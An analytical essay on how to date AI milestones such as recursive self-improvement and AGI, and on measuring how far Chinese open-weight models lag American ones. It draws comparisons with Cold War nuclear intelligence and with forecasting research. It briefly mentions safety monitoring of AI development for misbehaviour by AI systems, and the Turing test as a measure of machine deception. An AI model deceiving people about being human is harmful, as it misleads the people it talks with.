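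Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, so its date is not necessarily the date the threshold was crossed. Suppose an American analyst had declared in early August 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb because he expected a test that month. He would have been nearly right, but the event to date would still have been the test, and his forecast could have been checked within a few weeks. Anthropic's forecast can't be checked because the company didn't name the future models it had in mind or give the speed-up it expected from them.

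The company also had mixed incentives. Investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, which is a reason to declare early. But the policy's plans for this stage are expensive, and include recording all critical AI development work and monitoring it for misbehaviour by people or AI systems.

The threshold narrowed the argument. METR's plausible date, 15 July, is just under four months before 10 November, while different definitions of AGI can put its arrival years apart. But someone who requires an observed doubling and shares the doubts about METR's figures could still hold that it hasn't happened.

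### Google DeepMind's steady progress

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

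DeepMind's report doesn't contradict METR's, because the reports cover different companies, and one company may have sped up while the other hadn't. Each company also measured itself with its own index, so the same speed-up might have looked different at each.

DeepMind's report is harder to square with what its chief said a month later, but AI can be a major factor in progress without making it faster than before. Suppose ideas had become harder to find, so that without AI the pace would have dropped to 70% of its old level, and AI brought it back up to 100%. The index would rise as steadily as before, with AI responsible for 30% of the gains. Anthropic's two baselines would then give different results. Progress would be about 1.4 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than in the past.

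This explanation is weaker if Kavukcuoglu meant Argon, since DeepMind had given other reasons for that model's score. He may also have meant newer models, or the pace of releases, which can increase even while each release brings a smaller improvement.

The companies also set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "critical" level for self-improvement at a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that doubled its pace of progress would roughly reach Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

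### OpenAI's "critical" designation for Astra

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as reaching its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and launched the model on 3 September 2026. Anyone who accepts the designation can therefore say that OpenAI had crossed this threshold by that day.

Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. This is easier to judge than research acceleration because it concerns what one model can do. Testers can see whether an attack on a test system worked, and they don't need to know how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Even a few clear successes can be strong evidence, because each one proves that the model can do that task,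 whereas repeated failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

OpenAI still had to judge how many systems are "many", which ones count as well defended, and how much setup by testers counts as human help. Caution could also lead a company to designate a model earlier than a strict reading of the threshold allows. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model is obviously risky but technically below a threshold, Anthropic will act as if the model had crossed it.

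The launch date is also only the latest date on which OpenAI could have first had a model with this ability. OpenAI had Astra before releasing it, and an earlier internal model may have been good enough. A nuclear test has the same limitation, but seismometers and air filters detect the explosion whether or not the government announces it.

### What a foreign agency could do

An intelligence agency watching a foreign laboratory will usually see far less than METR saw at Anthropic. According to Brinsa, some of METR's most useful information was the date each model became available to most employees. An agency would probably need an informant or stolen records to learn that. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its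 old rate. Adding recent internal models made that argument hard to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The agency need not do worse at dating, because much of the trouble at Anthropic came from the question, which involves causes and a hypothetical world without AI. An agency can ask a simpler one. It could build a fixed set of well-defended systems and record the first day on which a rival's released model breaks into a stated number of them without help. The developer would have no say in the result. This would give the agency a date for that one ability, though the date might be months late if the rival did not release its best model.

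If the agency instead obtained an internal memo in which the rival declared a threshold met, Anthropic's case suggests that it should first check the exact terms of the declaration. The declaration could mean that the rival had measured the ability, expected it soon or could no longer rule it out.

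## What "months behind" measures

An analyst who can't say when a rival will reach AGI can still compare the rival's models with the leader's. The usual result is a lag, such as "China is three months behind", which means China's best model today matches the leader's best from three months ago. Analysts can measure this without defining AGI, because they use the leader's past models as the thresholds. But they can't use the lag to date AGI. If the leader could reach AGI at any time in the next five years, the range for a rival three months behind is just as wide.

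Most published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer or its partners. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so journalists often treat the lag as a gap between the two countries.

### A fixed level and a moving leader

"Catching up" can mean reaching a fixed level, such as the leader's score on 1 September, or reaching parity, which means equalling the leader's best model at the time. A rival that reaches a fixed level can't lose it, but it can lose parity whenever the leader releases a new model. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). It fell in the ranking because American companies had released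 better models.

The three-month figure for the best open-weight model comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The paper measures the lag at a fixed score, as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. If the lag is instead measured up to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, it is 52 days.

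Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and Raschka's lag doesn't tell anyone when Kimi will match that. Suppose a rival scores 94 and the leader scores 100 and gains 2 points a month. The rival's date for reaching 100 depends only on its own growth, but its date for parity depends on how much faster it grows than the leader:

time to parity = score gap ÷ (rival's growth rate − leader's growth rate)

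| Rival's gain per month | Months until it scores 100 | Months until parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | never |
| 2.5 points | 2.4 | 12 |
| 3 points | 2 | 6 |
| 4 points | 1.5 | 3 |

In the first row, the rival reaches every level the leader reached, but three months later, and never catches up. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" for a similar reason: the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks.

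### Points and months

Some sources report a gap in score instead of a lag. An analyst can convert the gap into a lag by dividing it by the rate at which the leader gained those points. A 6-point gap is a lag of three months if the leader gained 2 points a month, and six months if it gained 1. A rival's lag can therefore halve while the gap stays at 6 points, just because the leader has sped up.

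The rival has more reason to worry when the gap in capability grows while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the rival repeats everything the leader does exactly three months later. While the leader gains 1 point a month, the gap is 3 points. If the leader speeds up to 4 points a month, the gap grows to 12 points over the next three months, though the rival is three months behind throughout. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a three-month lag means the leader's models handle tasks about twice as long if the horizon doubles every three months, and eight times as long if it doubles every month.

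Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. Raschka's dates imply that the best public closed score rose from about 323 in early June to about 337 on 1 September, or 14 points in 84 days, and then another 31 points in the next 93 days. These figures are rough, because the first model to reach a level may have overshot it. But if they are about right, a three-month lag was twice as large in points in December as in September.

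When the leader releases a new model, the score gap also widens at once, but the lag barely changes. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 6.1 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, which widened the gap to almost 8 points but added only three days to Kimi's lag.

Averages make it even harder to convert a gap in points into a lag in months. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months and their average gap at about 7 points. In May 2026, the figures were four months and 8 points. Epoch compared the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting the points at that pace would give a lag about twice as long as Epoch's. An average gap and an average lag needn't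 convert into each other at any single growth rate, so quoting Epoch's months is safer than calculating new ones from its points.

### Why the figures disagree

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's figure for cybersecurity, a lag more than twice as long as Raschka's. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the scores behind it. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

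Part of the lag comes from counting back from October. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it was only about four or five months behind the same two models. The UK's AI Security Institute counts from one release to the other, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. So the British and Epoch figures are closer than they look. The starting day also affects averages. If a rival releases a new model every 90 days and is 60 days behind each time, its lag grows from 60 to 150 days between releases and averages 105.

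The choice of tests matters more. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind the leading American models and level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, it matched American models only two months old.

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. In its statistical model, a student of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

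1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then compared the abilities of Chinese and American models over time. DeepSeek's gap to GPT-5.5 varied widely between benchmarks. On three mathematics tests, where both models scored at least 96%, DeepSeek was never more than 3 points behind. On PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. A developer who mostly reports tests like the three mathematics ones will look nearly level with its rival.

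PortBench isn't public, so nobody can train a model on its questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six on public ones. CAISI's results warrant some suspicion because it belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The agreement between its results and the post's suggests that public tests make open models look several months less far behind than they are.

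Chinese models aren't consistently further behind in cybersecurity than they are overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which put it six months behind at its release, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but lost to both at building attacks that exploit them. For reasoning about photos of half-built furniture, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months.

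The table collects some of these lags with those from yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, who uses another Artificial Analysis index.

| Model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | CAISI's tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 months | tests DeepSeek reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI's tests, all subjects |
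| GLM-5.2 | about 4 months | CAISI's tests, cybersecurity |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months, in October | Epoch's cybersecurity index (Barry) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days in November, 93 in December | Progress Index (Raschka) |

### A gap of 3%

Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that this gap was 9% in May and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3%, the lowest on record, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model.

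How many months a 3% gap represents depends on how fast the leader's score is rising. At 1% a month, the gap is about three months, and at half a percent, it is about six. The percentage gap also tends to shrink as both scores approach full marks. Suppose the leader scores 80 and the rival 68, a gap of 15%, and later they score 97 and 94, a gap of 3%. The rival used to make 1.6 times as many mistakes as the leader and now makes twice as many. Bloomberg Intelligence may well have measured a real catch-up, but we can't tell from the percentage alone.

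Other measures moved the other way over the same weeks. In September, Kimi K3 was sliding down the rankings. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary from October, 佘 (2026) calls the previous two months bleak for Chinese models and says the top ten on several leaderboards had become almost entirely American. The two accounts could both be accurate, because when many models have nearly the same score, a rival can trail the best one by 3% and still rank tenth.

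### Countries, companies and unreleased models

The lag between open-weight and closed models does not measure how far China is behind the United States. Raschka also measured Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, and found it 177 days behind the best closed ones. That gap is between two American companies, because Amazon had not matched Anthropic. Among open-weight models alone, China leads by about three months.

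China also has closed models, and if one of them were better than its best open-weight model, the open-weight lag would overstate the national lag. There is little sign of this in Epoch AI's data from April, where Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

Unreleased models probably matter more. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the newsletter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot, but take months to release them, while Chinese companies use those months to improve their scores. If so, the public lag is too short:

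real lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release

If an American company holds its model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company holds its own for one, a three-month gap between the releases means a six-month gap between the models. Raschka mentions the same problem, and no outsider knows the delays well enough to correct for it.

A company can also publish a weaker model than the one it has. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. The published model's score on a cybersecurity test would therefore partly reflect that decision, not only what Moonshot can build.

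### Which claims the figures support

The claim that China has caught up is true in several senses. By 4 November, a Chinese company had published a model that matched, on one broad index, the best American model available to the public on 1 September. Chinese models have also come first on particular tests. 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest score Artificial Analysis had recorded in its runs of the test.

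None of the late-2026 figures supports the claim that China's best models equal America's. The gap on the Progress Index was 31 points in December, and Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, the closest to parity, was still a 3% shortfall. Someone who relies on that figure should be able to say which tests it covers and what 3% means on them.

The American outlet Axios made the boldest claim in 2026 with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. The model had beaten the best American models in tests of designing web pages and other interfaces. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*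 (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who thought it could narrow the gap "within 'weeks'", which might mean that the gap would shrink to weeks or that it would take weeks to shrink.

A week after the Axios article, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). This is strong evidence that Kimi K3 doesn't match those models at hacking, but it doesn't contradict the web-design result. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when American models scored 32%.

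Chinese sources tend to quote whichever number has just improved. China Daily, a state newspaper, prints the 3% alongside an estimate by Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University that China is two to three months behind, roughly one generation of models. The 3% is a gap in score and Zhang's estimate is a lag in time, and he may have had different models in mind, so the two figures don't necessarily support each other. 凤凰网 ran a headline saying that Kimi K3.1 Pro thrashes GPT-6 Astra with one hand tied. Kimi did beat Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, by 55 to 53, but Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

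佘 used the same index to announce that "China is back", because Kimi's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. Some of the difference may come from new questions, since Artificial Analysis changes the index's tests between versions, but Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 in the meantime.

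## How assessments change what counts as arrival

On 17 October 1949, seven weeks after the first Soviet nuclear test, CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter defended the agency's estimate before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In the transcript, which Burr quotes, he said that the estimate "was not too far off in the first place", that it contained an "error of a few months", and that he didn't think the CIA had been taken by surprise.

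Only the estimate's earliest possible date, mid-1950, supports his claim, and ten months is a lot to call "a few". Considering a bomb barely possible before mid-1950 also doesn't mean expecting one in mid-1950. Two older CIA papers would have supported his claim better, because they put the earliest date at the start of 1950, but the agency had dropped that date by the end of 1947.

General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had used an earliest date in the same way five days before. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States*, he told an audience in Ohio that the explosion came several months before the Joint Chiefs' earliest estimates. Bradley at least made clear that he meant the earliest date, though his listeners couldn't have known which date the Joint Chiefs had thought likely.

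Hillenkoetter's defence failed when the committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out the 1949 estimate's most probable date, mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chester Holifield defended the CIA by saying that nobody can order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Holifield's defence was better because it explained the error without trying to minimise it.

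McMahon could catch Hillenkoetter out because the CIA had written down both dates before the test and labelled one of them "most probable". The CIA's 1948 memo to Truman records that the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy had received the report. *Security and Intelligence* (1951), a text prepared for the committee, stated that the prediction had "missed the mark by a wide margin".

### Five ways to move an arrival

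Few people who predict a rival's arrival at AGI leave a record like that. If they never wrote down what would count as arrival, they can decide afterwards. Goalpost-shifting means changing what counts as success or arrival after evidence has begun to come in. It can make the declared date of arrival earlier as easily as later, though people usually accuse sceptics of it.

Assessments can change what counts as arrival by raising the threshold once a model passes it. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a machine can learn something nobody has taught it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes ARC as the intended new gold standard for testing AI, and notes that OpenAI's o3 had already partly overcome it. The 2026 version, ARC-AGI-3, is harder, so someone who defines arrival as "solves ARC" will get a later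 date from the new version than from the old one.

A company can announce that it has reached AGI by lowering the threshold. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" without showing that GPT-6 Astra met the definition in the company's charter. About a week earlier, according to Huxiu, Sam Altman had told TIME that the company was not quite at AGI.

A third way to change what counts as arrival is to switch to a different ability. TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026) reports on a book by the computer scientist Peter Denning, who rejects an assumption that AI research took from Alan Turing in 1950. Denning argues that AI will never master tacit knowledge, the kind people have but can't fully put into words. Enthusiasts switch abilities too, as when Axios declared that China had erased America's AI lead after a Chinese model won at designing web pages.

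An assessment can also switch from measuring what a system can do to measuring what people gain from it. OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare AGI without defining it. Huxiu reports that in 2023 the companies added a second trigger, a system able to generate profits of around $100 billion. Profit depends on prices and competitors as well as ability, so a highly capable model might never qualify if competition kept prices low. The companies agreed on this trigger in advance, so they changed the definition but did not shift the goalposts.

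The CIA had given mid-1953 as its estimate for the first Soviet bomb. It could have made a similar switch to military use by taking "having the bomb" to mean having a real arsenal. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and didn't produce them in quantity until 1953, so by that standard the estimate would have been excellent.

The last way an assessment can change what counts as arrival is to replace "has" with "could soon have". Altman told TIME that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he'd be willing to call AGI, and Anthropic declared that its threshold for faster research had been met because of models it expected to build. Both were open about looking ahead. Such a claim becomes misleading when other people repeat it without the "soon", much as American officials dropped "better than even" from the estimate that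 North Korea had a bomb.

### The AI effect and the Turing test

Researchers call one common form of goalpost-shifting the AI effect. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines it as assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then deciding that it doesn't once a machine succeeds. The opposite error is the ELIZA effect, in which people imagine intelligence in a simple program. It is named after a 1960s chatbot.

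The AI effect predates AI. In the 1930s, intelligence tests commonly included arithmetic, and testers gave it less weight after calculating machines spread. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) explains this shift by arguing that people reserve the word "intelligent" for exceptional abilities, and an ability stops being exceptional once a machine gives it to everyone. On this account, the threshold for intelligence can rise without anyone being dishonest.

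Turing expected experts to explain away any machine that passed for a person in his test, so he wanted ordinary people as judges. He also predicted that people would one day be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That hasn't happened yet, since Denning and many others still contradict people who say machines think.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have run the Turing test repeatedly and reported the results in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025).

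| Published | What the judge saw | Best AI judged human | People judged human | Jones and Bergen's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | one partner, in a public online game | 49.7% (GPT-4) | 66% | fell short of people |
| May 2024 | one partner, for five minutes | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% | passed |
| March 2025 | a person and an AI at once, for five minutes | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27% | passed |

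GPT-4 did little better in the Turing test in 2024 than in 2023, and both times real people beat it by at least 13 percentage points. The verdict changed mainly because Jones and Bergen lowered the standard. In 2023 they compared GPT-4 with people, while in 2024 they counted it as a pass if judges couldn't reliably tell that GPT-4 was a machine. The lower standard is still reasonable, and they registered their plan before running the experiment. The 2025 result meets both standards.

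Anyone dating the machine's arrival by the Turing test can therefore choose May 2024 or March 2025, and newspaper readers might choose a third date. A journal published the 73% result on 19 May 2026, according to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026). Three weeks later, Rao's *AI has passed the Turing test* (2026) reported the result as news, though it was more than a year old. By September, The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) was calling for a new benchmark.

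There is good evidence that the Turing test is a poor measure of intelligence, even though the timing looks like a textbook case of the AI effect. In the 2025 experiment, judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time and GPT-4o, a far more capable system, 21% of the time. GPT-4.5 reached 73% when Jones and Bergen told it to adopt a humanlike persona. Turing himself expected that a machine would have to make mistakes in arithmetic to pass, so a machine can fail because it is too good at arithmetic.

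Jones and Bergen also pointed out the problem in 2023, when GPT-4 was still failing the Turing test. They found that judges relied mostly on linguistic style and social or emotional traits, and concluded that intelligence in the narrow sense isn't enough to pass. They still thought the test was useful for measuring whether a machine can deceive people. A critic who first noticed these weaknesses in 2026 may be just as right, but outsiders have less reason to trust the criticism.

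### Had China caught up in January 2025?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025 and reported that it matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek was roughly on par with the best American models. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older.

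Both claims were defensible because they were about different models. R1's test scores resembled those of the best American model the public could use. Amodei's figure was for V3, the general model on which DeepSeek had built R1. He thought that training models to reason was so new that several companies could briefly do it well, and that V3 was better evidence of DeepSeek's real position.

Even people who agreed to judge R1 by its scores could disagree about the lag:

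- OpenAI had released the full o1 on 5 December 2024, so R1 came 46 days later.
- OpenAI had released a preview of o1 on 12 September, which makes the lag 130 days.
- OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December but hadn't released it. R1 didn't match o3, so by this comparison China hadn't caught up at all.

Comparing R1 with o3 is lopsided unless the comparison includes any models DeepSeek had not yet released, and outsiders didn't know what those were. It was close to true that January that China had caught up with the best model on sale, but R1 alone couldn't establish the much bigger claim that China had caught up with America.

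That May, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil that R1 had surprised analysts who didn't realise how quickly AI capabilities spread between countries. They care more about which country puts AI to use, and they added that China was well behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work they cite, had argued for this focus on adoption before R1 came out. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply it to both countries and still give their estimate of the gap between models. All this counts against the objection a hostile reader could raise, that they changed the standard just as China was closing in on models.

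### "Almost right"

Writing a forecast down doesn't stop people from defending it after it fails. Over two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked hundreds of political experts to predict hundreds of outcomes (Bet On It, *Tackling Tetlock*). He published the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, which Collins summarises in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had doctorates and averaged 12 years in their field. For each question, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government gaining strength, losing it or staying the same. They barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome an equal chance, which Tetlock called a chimp.

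When Tetlock confronted experts with their failed forecasts, many said they had been almost right. Others said they had made "the right mistake" because they had erred on the side of caution. Some said only the timing was off, because the trend they had seen would eventually prevail. Many also remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had.

Any of these defences can be true, and some events do nearly happen. But Tetlock found that almost no expert who claimed a near miss made the same allowance for other people. A common rule for scoring forecasts shows why they might not want to. It penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one analyst gave a 90% chance that a rival would reach some threshold by 2026, another gave 10%, and the rival just missed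 it.

| | Gave 90% | Gave 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as "didn't happen" | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Scored as "half happened" (0.5) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Scoring the near miss as half an arrival rescues the first analyst, but only by taking away everything the second had earned.

The excuse that "only the timing was off" has a different weakness. Collins points out that the experts who relied on long-term trends had very different ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading. The excuse also can't rescue a wrong forecast of when a rival will arrive, because timing is all that such a forecast predicts.

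Tetlock divided his experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. When events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs 59% as far as probability theory required, given the odds they had stated, and hedgehogs moved theirs 19% as far. Foxes also predicted better, and none of the adjustments Tetlock made to allow for the hedgehogs' defences eliminated the difference.

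Later critics have mostly disputed how badly the experts performed. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked hard questions with a narrow choice of answers, which favored random guessing in the comparison. Another economist, John Cochrane, defended hedgehogs. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book or a later symposium had already considered each of Cochrane's arguments. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a commentary on some of Tetlock's longer-range forecasts, found that individual forecasters did beat chance, but neither this finding nor the earlier objections show that the experts' excuses were sound.

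*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such excuses matter for nuclear weapons. The study scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about which states would declare a bomb and test one, then rescored them as if disputed cases and close calls had gone the other way. Counting India as a declared nuclear power from 1988 left the average scores for five-year forecasts unchanged. Scoring the forecasts as if Iran had got the bomb in 2008 increased the experts' lead over the other forecasters from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With only 15 experts across the two years, the study is too small to settle much. But if the forecasters' ranking stays the same under every plausible way of coding the outcome, those who scored worse can't blame the coding.

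AI forecasts can fail just as plainly when the event is clear. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with strong forecasting records in its tournament gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level that month. A forecaster might blame bad luck, but could hardly dispute that it happened.

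### Who gains from an early or late date

AI companies have strong reasons to announce AGI early. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that company leaders have promised it within a few years, that investors may have priced in the promise, and that appearing to be ahead attracts customers and staff. But a company may prefer a later date if arrival would trigger costly safeguards, and a later declaration would have let Microsoft keep its share of OpenAI's revenue for longer. Huxiu adds that the companies building AGI also wrote its best-known definitions.

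An intelligence agency that wants more money benefits if a rival seems close. The Joint Committee's 1951 text concluded directly from the missed forecast that "almost no effort can be too great" in atomic intelligence. Once a rival has arrived, though, the agency would rather make its mistake look small, as Hillenkoetter did.

Governments can gain from claims that a rival is catching up or that it is far behind. If the rival is catching up, that is a reason to spend more or restrict chip exports. If it is far behind, that suggests existing policy works and may attract investors. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek argued for export controls, so a lag of seven to ten months was convenient for him. Wang's company sold services to the American government and might have gained from a closer race. Their motives are a reason to check the figures, but don't make either wrong.

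Sceptics also have reputations to protect. Someone who has written a book saying that AI will never do something loses credibility if it ever does, and so has a strong reason to find fault with a test it passes, while someone who predicted AGI by 2026 has just as strong a reason to accept a lenient test.

Still, motives can be a very poor guide to bias. Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation experts raised fewer false alarms than other forecasters. They had expected the experts to exaggerate the danger, since that makes their subject more important. When the experts put the chance of a state going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

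### Telling revision from goalpost-shifting

*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* gives two explanations for why researchers keep replacing tests of AI. They may be changing the standard to exclude machines, or they may be learning what intelligence is. A new test can fit either explanation, so the way to tell which applies is to look at how people treated the old test.

If passing a test would tell someone nothing, then failing it should have told them nothing either. This follows from probability theory:

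confidence now = (chance of a pass × confidence after a pass) + (chance of a failure × confidence after a failure)

Suppose an analyst is 30% confident that a rival's model has some ability, and thinks the model has a 40% chance of passing a test for it. If a failure would lower the analyst's confidence to 10%, a pass has to raise it to 60%, because the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 30% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%). An analyst who would have counted a failure as evidence but dismisses a pass breaks this rule, as does an enthusiast who counts every pass as evidence but blames every failure on the test.

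The rule allows honest revision, because people often learn more about a model than its score. If a model turns out to have passed by memorising the answers, its pass is worth much less than the analyst expected. The analyst should then be able to show what the model lacks, for example by changing the questions and watching it fail. Someone who can't point to anything the model still gets wrong has a weak case for replacing the test.

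Outsiders can check whether an analyst announced the change before the result came in, though they can't see what the analyst would have concluded from the opposite result. Jones and Bergen's criticism of the Turing test does well on this check, and Hillenkoetter's choice of date does badly. An honest analyst will sometimes fail it, since some flaws in a test show only when a model exploits them.

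They can also check whether the analyst applies the change to both countries. An analyst who says test scores prove little when a Chinese model does well, but cites them when an American model does, is favoring one country. So is an analyst who compares one country's unreleased models with the other's public ones. If a stricter standard for AGI means a rival hasn't arrived, it may also mean the analyst's own country hasn't, and the analyst should admit it.

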